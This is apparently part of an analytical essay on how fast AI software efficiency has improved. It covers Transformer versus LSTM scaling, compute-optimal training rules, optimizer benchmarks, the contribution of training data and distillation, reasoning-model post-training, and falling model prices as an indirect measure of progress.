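To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in compute. The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, and the team concluded that the later changes had little effect on the exponent. Over a ten-million-fold increase in compute, however, even that small difference would about double the modern version's advantage over the Retro Transformer.

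The other change whose value grows with scale is in how a developer divides a compute budget between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute would mean roughly 3.2 times as much of each. They trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this, and the new rule is named after it. Models that followed the Kaplan rule were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

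Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction without training any models. They assumed the Chinchilla scaling law is right and worked out how much compute the Kaplan rule wastes. The two rules give similar results near 10^20 FLOP. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute budget the team uses for 2023, the Chinchilla rule is 3.7 times as efficient. At 10^24 FLOP, their formula gives a factor of about 18.

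At the 2023 budget, the extrapolated lines imply that the Transformer is 352 times as efficient as the LSTM if its developer follows the Kaplan rule. Following the Chinchilla rule instead multiplies that gain by 3.7, and changes with roughly constant gains multiply it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000, or 2.8-fold a year, in the estimate by Ho and colleagues. That figure of 3,360 leaves out datasets and tokenizers, which would close most of the gap if their rough gains of 3 and 1.6 also multiply.

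Because the factors multiply, the team divides the credit using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. On this basis, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the gain, and the switch from LSTM to Transformer alone accounts for 72 percent. At 10^16 FLOP, however, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that the team attributes to hardware over a decade.

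### How firm is the total?

The total has changed from version to version. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes 21,400-fold from an earlier version. That figure is so much higher partly because it runs to 2025 and so assumes a larger compute budget. But the total for 2012 to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 was 6,930-fold, about twice the latest figure for the same years. The share due to scale-dependent changes has been much steadier. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the research group's own summary of an early version, put it at 91 percent.

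Such a long extrapolation can be expected to give an unstable total. The largest Transformer runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the 2023 budget. The fitted lines match the measured points closely, with an R² of at least 0.98, but this does not show that they stay straight up to the 2023 budget. The team recalculated the total with the difference between the two exponents a quarter larger or smaller, keeping the error at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, and got totals from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponents without holding any measured point fixed, the range was 17 to 2.16 million, but those lines no longer fit the small models, so the narrower range is fairer. The experiments are compatible with the estimate of 22,000 from the published models, which falls within the narrower range, but they would also have been compatible with an estimate 40 times smaller.

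The LSTM line is less well supported than the Transformer line. Other teams have measured similar exponents for Transformers, including 0.092 to 0.106 in one study with the same tokenizer, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They say that more extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's results. For example, their small LSTM reached an error of 6.5 with the amount of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) that earlier work recommended, and 5.9 without dropout. However, the experiments may understate the Transformer's advantage on longer texts, because all the models processed passages of only 128 tokens.

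The team also ran no experiments on data. A model's error at predicting text depends on the text, so models trained on different datasets are hard to compare by this measure. The study covers only the period up to 2023, before most of the work on models that reason before they answer. It explains where the efficiency of pre-training came from in the decade of the Transformer, but it is a poor guide to how fast efficiency has improved since then.

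The finding that progress was concentrated in two changes is better supported than any of the totals, because it holds in all the team's sensitivity tests. It also makes the trend hard to extrapolate, since a rate averaged over one architectural switch and one corrected planning rule gives little indication of when the next such change will come.

### One series of models, two rates of progress

Scale dependence also makes it hard to define a single rate of software progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a laboratory that trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with exponentially growing compute and never changes the design. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token.

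Under the fitted exponents, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM can grow 63 percent a year without any discoveries. If the laboratory raises its compute 3.5-fold each year, the advantage grows annually by a factor of 3.5^0.39, or about 1.63.

Both growth rates describe the same models, with the same errors and the same training compute, and both are correct. They differ because a rate of efficiency growth depends on the reference algorithm as well as the series of models, and the rate is usually quoted without the reference algorithm. This problem would remain even if forecasters knew how progress would continue. A forecaster who was certain that efficiency measured against LSTMs would grow by 63 percent a year for another decade still would not know whether the laboratory's method in ten years would be any better than its method today.

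Comparing against a recent method shows what has improved since that method appeared. The measured improvement still applies only to a particular amount of compute, so a rate of progress needs both a named reference and a stated scale. The fit by Ho and colleagues has neither in this sense. Its formula assumes that better software brings the same proportional benefit at every scale, so it can count the Transformer's advantage, which grows with scale, as a steady supply of new improvements.

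The zero in the example depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as dense ones. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. In both, the gain rises with compute. If these studies are right, the series would also show some growth when measured against dense Transformers. That growth would also come from compute alone, so the objection to the measure still applies.

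Holding compute fixed shows more clearly what software contributes by itself. Using the earlier version of the study, Forethought compares the 21,400-fold efficiency gain along the actual path of growing compute with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP. At constant compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months, rather than about every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain still comes from the switch from LSTM to Transformer. Forethought argues that this can count for or against a software-driven explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

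### Speed-ups that shrink

An improvement can also become less valuable as models grow. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, the combined gain from layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. They still class these improvements as "compute-independent" because all of them help, or at least do no harm, at both sizes. They contrast them with multi-query attention and sparse attention, which simplify attention, the operation by which a Transformer compares tokens. These two had gains of 0.67 and 0.52 in the smaller model, meaning that they made training less efficient, and 0.93 and 0.96 in the larger one.

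Two model sizes so close together are weak evidence for a trend, and the team stopped every run after 50,000 steps, when full training of the larger model would take about 600,000. The reported gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model is also hard to reconcile with the team's own definition, which should give at least 1 because that model reached a lower error than the baseline ever did. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain from the Transformer itself at 20-fold to 50-fold, but they took that figure from the translation results in the original 2017 paper rather than from their own runs.

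A much more careful study, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), compared ten optimizers with AdamW on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for years, and developers of rival optimizers have often claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. For models up to about half a billion parameters, the researchers tuned every optimizer separately, changing one hyperparameter at a time, keeping any change that helped, and repeating until nothing improved.

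Much of the claimed advantage came from comparing new optimizers with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many earlier comparisons had copied AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that correcting only the learning rate in that recipe could make a 0.1-billion-parameter model train up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed without being better than a well-tuned AdamW.

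No rival optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW baseline. The best ones, including Muon, lost most of their lead as models grew and were only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the lead no longer showed up in benchmark scores. Models trained on the most data averaged 67.15 percent across ten benchmarks with AdamW and 66.98 percent with Muon. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

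Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimizers could reverse during a run. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and some optimizers benefit from this more than others. A team that stops its test runs early to save money may therefore pick the wrong optimizer.

The shrinking lead also depended on tuning. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Muon and two similar optimizers on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer on the smallest model, then used mathematical rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) for larger models. With these rules, all three stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW. When they left the settings unchanged, the advantage quickly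 disappeared as the models grew.

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) came to partly agree with this view in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*. With ordinary weight decay, Muon was again only about 10 percent faster at 1.2 billion parameters. When they replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the size of each set of parameters constant, the speed-up was 20 to 30 percent, and it grew with longer training. The modified Muon also beat AdamW in a single comparison at 8 billion parameters, although the team chose the settings for both runs by hand. Muon's gain therefore probably persists at larger sizes, but it is well below the twofold speed-up that some had claimed.

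This history makes the LSTM result look less secure. For Muon, the apparent effect of scale changed when researchers adjusted two settings, and they had working theories of how those settings should change with size. Nobody has put comparable effort into tuning LSTMs. I doubt better tuning would overturn the LSTM result, because it would have to remove a much larger difference than it did for Muon, but it could easily change the figure of 352.

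### What it takes to check one result

These disputes show why a laboratory's report of a 20 percent saving is hard to confirm cheaply. Small measurement errors matter because a language model's error falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues note that the exponent relating error to compute can be as low as 0.05. A 2 percent change in the model's error then corresponds to a change of about 40 percent (2/0.05) in estimated compute, so a slightly wrong learning rate can produce or hide the whole saving.

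One remedy that takes little compute is to tune small models far more thoroughly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and fitted scaling laws to the best result at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters per size, they could not find a usable scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are especially sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

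Models of 4 million parameters train in under an hour on a single chip, so 256 runs would take one chip less than eleven days, which a university can afford. Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a model of about this size with a handful of learning rates, so the smaller gains in their table could partly reflect tuning. Their scaling experiments were more thorough, with eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes, but still left most of the other settings untested.

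Thorough tuning makes a small experiment reliable for small models, but Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating to larger ones still compounds small errors. They recommend using such experiments more to learn which of two designs improves faster with size than to predict exact results. They tested this approach on whether to place normalisation before or after each layer's main calculation, and found that placing it before works better as models grow, a conclusion the field had taken years to reach.

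König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that experiments on small models alone can never establish that a result carries over to large ones. That requires further experiments at a larger scale. Forecasts from small models are sometimes very accurate, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But König and colleagues also list many failures, especially where the training recipe changes along with the size, and a new improvement is by definition a change in the recipe.

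Small tests can also lead researchers to discard the best ideas. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may hurt small models but help large ones, and a laboratory that screened ideas only at small scale would miss them. Josephson, who worked on the study with Sanderson, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that scale-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain so far. Tom Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that software progress has not slowed even though laboratories now run fewer experiments at the full scale of their largest models. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. On that account, laboratories don't need a full-scale run to test each idea, but a convincing test requires more computing power as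 their largest models grow.

AI systems that do research face the same problem. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters and then one with 22 million. The agent reused its earlier settings for the larger model and rechecked them only after a person prompted it to. Three of its earlier conclusions turned out to be wrong for the larger model. For example, blending pairs of training images had lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the small model but raised it by 0.77 in the large one. The larger model also had to sort images into 100 categories instead of 10, so the harder task may explain the reversals as much as the model's size does.

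## How much of the gain comes from data, distillation and post-training

Experiments on architectures and optimizers keep the training text constant, but laboratories have changed their text a great deal. Trends across published models mix both kinds of change, because researchers count as software progress any improvement that additional training compute does not explain. That remainder can include better text, distillation from a larger model and extra training on solved exercises. Calling the remainder "algorithmic progress" is misleading if most of it came from data.

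The share of the gain that better data can explain depends on the test. In 2024, Ho and colleagues measured models' error in predicting a few standard collections of text. Adding mathematics exercises to the training data may barely improve a model's ability to predict Wikipedia but greatly improve its mathematics score. Better data may therefore explain little of the 2.8-fold yearly gain they found, and much more of the gains that other studies measured with benchmarks. In *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a participant made this point about the study by Gundlach and colleagues, which also uses prediction error. One of the study's coauthors replied that the link between prediction error and performance on other tasks is neither straightforward nor well understood.

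### The case for data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's much more capable Qwen3. The two models have practically the same design, so Millidge attributes almost all the difference to their training data. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic data (text generated by AI models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions similar to those in benchmarks. Millidge likens the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't include such questions.

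Millidge also cites laboratories' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data and expert-written examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as Millidge could tell. This spending shows that laboratories value such data, but it doesn't measure how much training compute the data saves. The comparison of models doesn't establish that either, because Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better. Millidge admits to having no detailed evidence and proposes training models with an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, with the same compute each time.

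Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a larger version of that experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is a scrape of the whole web filtered by a program trained to predict which pages improve a model.

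Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and used budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP to see how scores rose with compute. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data had a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipe a gain of 3.7. On the logarithmic scale that Gundlach and colleagues used to divide credit, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain.

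That share holds only if the two gains multiply, which would give about 44-fold over the six years. But when Patel and Han measured the new recipe and new data together, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The two improvements evidently overlap, so the split depends on which one is credited first. If data is credited with its full factor of 12, a factor of only about 1.25 is left for the recipe. If the recipe is credited with its full 3.7, about 4 is left for data, and the two contributions are nearly equal.

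Patel and Han nevertheless call the gains mostly independent. The sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88 percent of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. But they trained each combination only once for this test, and a good average fit does not rule out a large overlap between the oldest and newest methods.

Patel and Han's design also leaves out the two changes that mattered most in the study by Gundlach and colleagues, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and the correction of Kaplan's mistaken rule for model size. The chosen recipes had already switched to the Transformer by 2019. Patel and Han also searched for the best model size for each combination, so no recipe could lose efficiency by following the Kaplan rule. Both studies can therefore be right about the improvements they measured.

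Patel and Han doubt that their result carries over directly to the largest models. Many changes to model design matter because they stop large training runs from failing, which small runs don't need. Small models also benefit more from careful filtering because they have less capacity to waste on poor text. For a large model, strict filtering can leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times. Both effects would reduce data's share of the gain for the largest models.

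The choice of benchmarks matters too. Models trained on The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of programming or legal knowledge might have ranked the datasets differently.

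### How different were the older datasets?

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared datasets at a much larger scale, keeping the training recipe fixed at each model size and changing only the text. At 6.9 billion parameters and 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP of training compute, models trained on four well-known older datasets scored between 34.2 and 36.9 on a set of 22 tasks, where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. A model trained on the paper's own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 44.1.

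Gundlach and colleagues interpret these results as a tenfold efficiency gain for DCLM-Baseline, but a difference of at most threefold between most of the older web datasets. On that reading, choosing better web text contributed little until about 2024 and then a lot at once. This counts against data as the explanation for the steady trend up to 2023, but it is compatible with the larger gain that Patel and Han found, because their period includes newer datasets.

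The improvement came mainly from a simple filter. Li and colleagues trained a text classifier to recognise pages that resembled answers to instructions or posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and kept the top tenth. A model trained on these pages scored 3.5 points higher than one trained on the best of the more conventional selections, such as pages that resembled Wikipedia. The chosen pages probably look more like benchmark questions and answers, which fits Millidge's argument. But the models had not simply memorised the tests. When the team deleted the MMLU questions and answer options it found in the training text and trained a new model, the MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7 percent.

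### Counting the teacher

Distillation makes gains harder to account for because the usual compute figures for a small "student" model leave out the larger "teacher" model it learns from. Developers train the student to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word. These probabilities carry more information than the correct word alone, so the student can learn faster. Synthetic data written by a large model can have a similar effect, and Epoch AI notes that the usual compute figures leave out the large model there too.

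Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, trained a smaller model to imitate Google's language model BERT. The smaller model had 40 percent fewer parameters and scored 77.0 on a collection of language tests, 97 percent of BERT's 79.5. Epoch AI quotes a claim that training it took only 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT, which, taken at face value, implies an efficiency gain of about 33-fold.

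If BERT cost 100 units of compute and DistilBERT cost 3, the gain depends on how many students share the cost of the teacher:

| What the count includes | Compute per student | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student only | 3 | 33× |
| Teacher, used for 1 student | 103 | 0.97× |
| Teacher, shared by 10 students | 13 | 7.7× |
| Teacher, shared by 100 students | 4 | 25× |

With a single student, distillation costs slightly more than training BERT and produces a slightly worse model.

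The 3 percent figure is itself doubtful, because Sanh and colleagues give no compute figure for BERT. They trained DistilBERT on eight chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours, and compared this with RoBERTa, a related model trained on 1,024 chips for one day, or 24,576 chip-hours. That ratio is 2.9 percent, so the 3 percent figure seems to come from confusing RoBERTa with BERT.

DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's score but only about three-quarters of its lead over ELMo, an older model that scored 68.7 on the same tests, or 86 percent of BERT's score. DistilBERT also took part of BERT's training directly, because it started with a copy of every second layer of BERT. When it started from random values instead, its score fell by 3.69 points.

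*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) tested when distillation saves compute, using models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training only when the student's training budget stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and only when the teacher already existed or had other uses. A stronger teacher could produce a worse student if the gap in ability between them was too large.

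A company that already has a large model only needs to count the cost of training the student. But an intelligence explosion depends on new abilities, which someone has to create before anyone can distil them, so a calculation of the cost of progress towards one should include training the teacher. Some students in the experiments outperformed their teachers, but Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation could not reach a lower error than ordinary training when both had enough data or compute.

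Outsiders often can't determine how much of a teacher model's compute to count toward the student. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a version of its reasoning model R1 on V2.5, distilled from that version as part of V3's training, and then built the released R1 on V3. But distillation doesn't explain all the measured progress. Some of the studies that Epoch AI reviewed tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and still found very fast gains.

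### Training models to reason

Post-training leaves another gap in accounts of AI progress. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model. Developers train such models to work through a problem at length before replying, largely by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimates how much pre-training compute would have given the same improvement as reasoning training.

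One analysis fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores in OpenAI's GPT series, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute would have been needed to match o1's score. On a set of difficult science questions, the estimate was about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, o1's probable predecessor. Estimates for other OpenAI models and for Anthropic's Claude were broadly similar, with a central value of about 10-fold and a range from no gain to 100-fold. Matching each reasoning model to its predecessor was partly guesswork, since the companies had not said exactly which model each one came from.

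Only part of the gain is a saving in training. For Claude, Ho and Berg attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer reasoning when the model answers. The two parts multiply, so if the total gain is 10-fold, each would be worth about 3.2-fold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended reasoning mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20.

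The extra tokens matter for an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, because the argument for one relies on running huge numbers of AI researchers. If each answer takes 20 times as many tokens from a model of the same size, the same chips can produce only about a twentieth as many answers. The better answers may still be worth the extra tokens.

The benefit of reasoning also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, and scores rose little on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken. Mathematics scores rose greatly, possibly because a program can check the answers during training. Reasoning would therefore add far more to a rate of software progress measured on mathematics than to one measured on writing.

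Ho and Berg's gain is also a one-time step. Estimating a yearly rate would require knowing how much compute each company spends on post-training, and in February 2026 Epoch AI found too little public data to estimate a trend. Anthropic had published a figure of threefold a year for post-training, but called it informal and gave no reasoning. The missing data matter more now that companies have shifted spending toward post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI made GPT-5 with less training compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller model.

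Missing figures for post-training compute can make increased spending on compute look like better software. Suppose a company keeps pre-training at 100 units of compute and raises post-training from 2 units to 100. Its total compute almost doubles, but a database that records only pre-training shows no increase, so an analyst using it would attribute any resulting improvement to software progress.

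### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes, who describes himself as far from an expert on the subject, divides these improvements into five categories in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*:

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Optimizers, mixture-of-experts designs | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the Transformer and correct settings for it |
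| Handling longer texts | Forms of attention that use less memory | Important, but no figure |
| Fitting software to hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 3× to 20× for a given set-up, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, filtering, distillation | Important, but no overall figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | Not really measurable as efficiency |

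As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on the 22 tasks from DataComp-LM. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting software to hardware and 8 from data. Only the learning algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, so together they imply a 40-fold compute-equivalent gain in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. This is close to the 1.57-fold a year that Patel and Han measured, but Byrnes chose the factors to fit the 600-fold total.

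Gains in the hardware category are easy to count twice. Suppose a laboratory uses 60 percent of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, communication delays lower the figure to 40 percent, and its engineers restore it to 60. An analyst who credits the engineers with a 1.5-fold gain and also counts the new chips at full value has counted the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that this inflates Dario Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain a year. One commenter's figures support the idea that such engineering mostly keeps pace with larger clusters. Developers used 30 percent of a single chip's speed in a 2019 project, and 38 to 43 percent across 16,000 chips for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

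The same commenter thought Byrnes underrated algorithms. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute, and without distillation or data aimed at benchmarks. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

Another commenter objected to the categories themselves. Reasoning training can count as an efficiency gain, since it lets a smaller model match a larger one. Synthetic data may also be the product of a better algorithm, as with AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. And practice problems for reasoning and the method for learning from them are useless without each other. This last point is hard to answer, because when two improvements work only together, no measurement can separate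 their contributions.

The commenter also argued that distillation gives small models a single jump, after which they improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answered that better teacher models keep producing better student models of any given size. Both views imply that small models' continuing gains depend on progress in large models, and therefore on whatever compute that progress requires.

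### What automated researchers could speed up

Buying data takes money and human experts' time, and adding AI researchers would not directly increase either. Millidge concludes that covering every skill this way would be slow, expensive and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. A participant in the LessWrong discussion replied that AI could automate the process by finding skills that models lack, building tasks to train those skills and training the next model. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but not stop it.

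Filtering existing text looks easier to automate. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who noted that automated researchers could find many such improvements by trial and error. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that the trials can take little compute. They compared ten ways of selecting data on models with 412 million parameters, which took about 26 chip-hours each to train, and again on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which took 3,700. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84, which rose to 0.96 when the smaller models had 1.4 billion parameters. But most public text collections are drawn from the same archive of web pages, which limits what better filtering can achieve.

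Building training tasks is largely software work, which AI systems can increasingly do, though models still need compute to practise on the tasks. Epoch AI raises the possibility that better tasks alone could drive a software explosion. That would be most plausible for skills where a program can check the answers. New learning algorithms probably depend more on compute, because researchers have to test whether they work at larger scales. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that laboratories already spend most of their compute budgets on experiments.

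How much automation would speed up software progress depends on how much of that progress comes from research, not only on the overall rate. Suppose software improves fourfold a year, with research and data bought from human experts each contributing a factor of 2. If automation triples the pace of research but the supply of expert data stays the same, software would improve 16-fold a year (2^3 × 2). If all the progress had come from research, it would improve 64-fold (4^3).

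## Falling prices as an indirect measure

The estimates so far concern the compute needed to train a model, which companies often keep secret, but the prices they charge customers for using the model are public. Anyone can calculate the cost of a benchmark score by multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens the model uses. If the cost of reaching the same score falls over time, efficiency has improved or profit margins have shrunk.

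Prices reflect the cost of inference (running a finished model) and only indirectly the cost of training. Direct figures on inference are also scarce because, as *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes, companies generally don't release them. Many improvements also involve several chips at once or combine many users' requests, so it is hard to tell how much hardware one answer took. But if companies compete to sell access to the same model, its price should roughly follow the cost of running it.

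### Thirteenfold a year

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7-fold to 10-fold a year for games and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics. The detailed data start in 2023, but coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since late 2021.

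Roodman and Bye's main example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye put the fall in price at 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year.

This is much faster than their average, partly because a score of 75 percent was still expensive to reach in early 2025. Across the benchmarks, the price of reaching a score falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. The first model to reach a score may also be larger than necessary, much as Grok 3 used more training compute than its score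 required.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price per token was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. But reasoning models generate many more tokens for each answer, so an answer can become more expensive even while tokens become cheaper.

### What a price contains

The price of an answer is roughly a product:

price = tokens per answer × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

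The number of operations per token depends mainly on the size of the model or, in a mixture-of-experts design, the size of the part that is active. The cost per operation depends on the chips and how efficiently the provider uses them. The markup is the ratio of price to cost, which is below 1 if the provider sells at a loss.

Suppose the price of reaching some score falls 12-fold in a year, for these made-up reasons:

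| Change | Effect on price |
|---|---|
| The provider cuts its price from 2 times cost to 1.25 times cost | 1.6× cheaper |
| New chips do the same arithmetic for two-thirds of the cost | 1.5× cheaper |
| Better serving software gets a quarter more work from each chip | 1.25× cheaper |
| A new model has an eighth as many active parameters | 8× cheaper |
| The new model writes twice as many tokens per answer | 2× dearer |

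The factors multiply to 12 (1.6 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 8 ÷ 2). Only the last three, which multiply to 5, would affect a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, so it could produce five times as many answers as before.

The price of an answer can also fall without any gain in training efficiency. The smaller model may be distilled from a larger one, in which case most of the training compute went into the larger model. The developer may also have trained the smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This takes more training compute than necessary, but the company saves money each time a customer uses the model.

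### Removing profit and hardware

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove the effects of markups and hardware from the price trend. They took prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares models. They then multiplied each model's lowest available price per token by the number of tokens it had used in Epoch AI's tests. This gave 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The third test was a set of practice papers for AIME, a school mathematics competition.

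The team dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted the formula

ln(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × t

to the rest. Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which allows for the fact that scores cannot go above 100 percent. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−c) a year.

To reduce the effect of profit margins, they repeated the fit with only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so none should be able to charge much more than it costs to run. Finally, they assumed hardware costs fall by 30 percent a year and divided the result by 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

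| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| AIME practice papers | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32) | Too few models | Too few models |

The figures are the factors by which prices fall each year, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. On GPQA Diamond, the total of 5.3 is the product of 1.15 for competition, 1.43 for hardware and 3.2 for everything else, including smaller models, better data, distillation and better serving software. The team calls this remainder algorithmic progress. On AIME, competition appears to account for a factor of 2.5, but the intervals are too wide to be sure. Open and closed models may differ in technology as well as in profit.

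The choice of models affects the result more than the team's headline of "around 3×" suggests. Without the filter for price and score, the price of open models on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than improvements in hardware alone should have produced. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers optimise many models for other things, such as speed, and that a customer who cares about cost will pick the cheapest adequate model. That is a good reason to use the filter to measure the best available price. But the filter keeps expensive early models, which had few rivals, and removes expensive later ones, so the filtered trend does not describe models in general.

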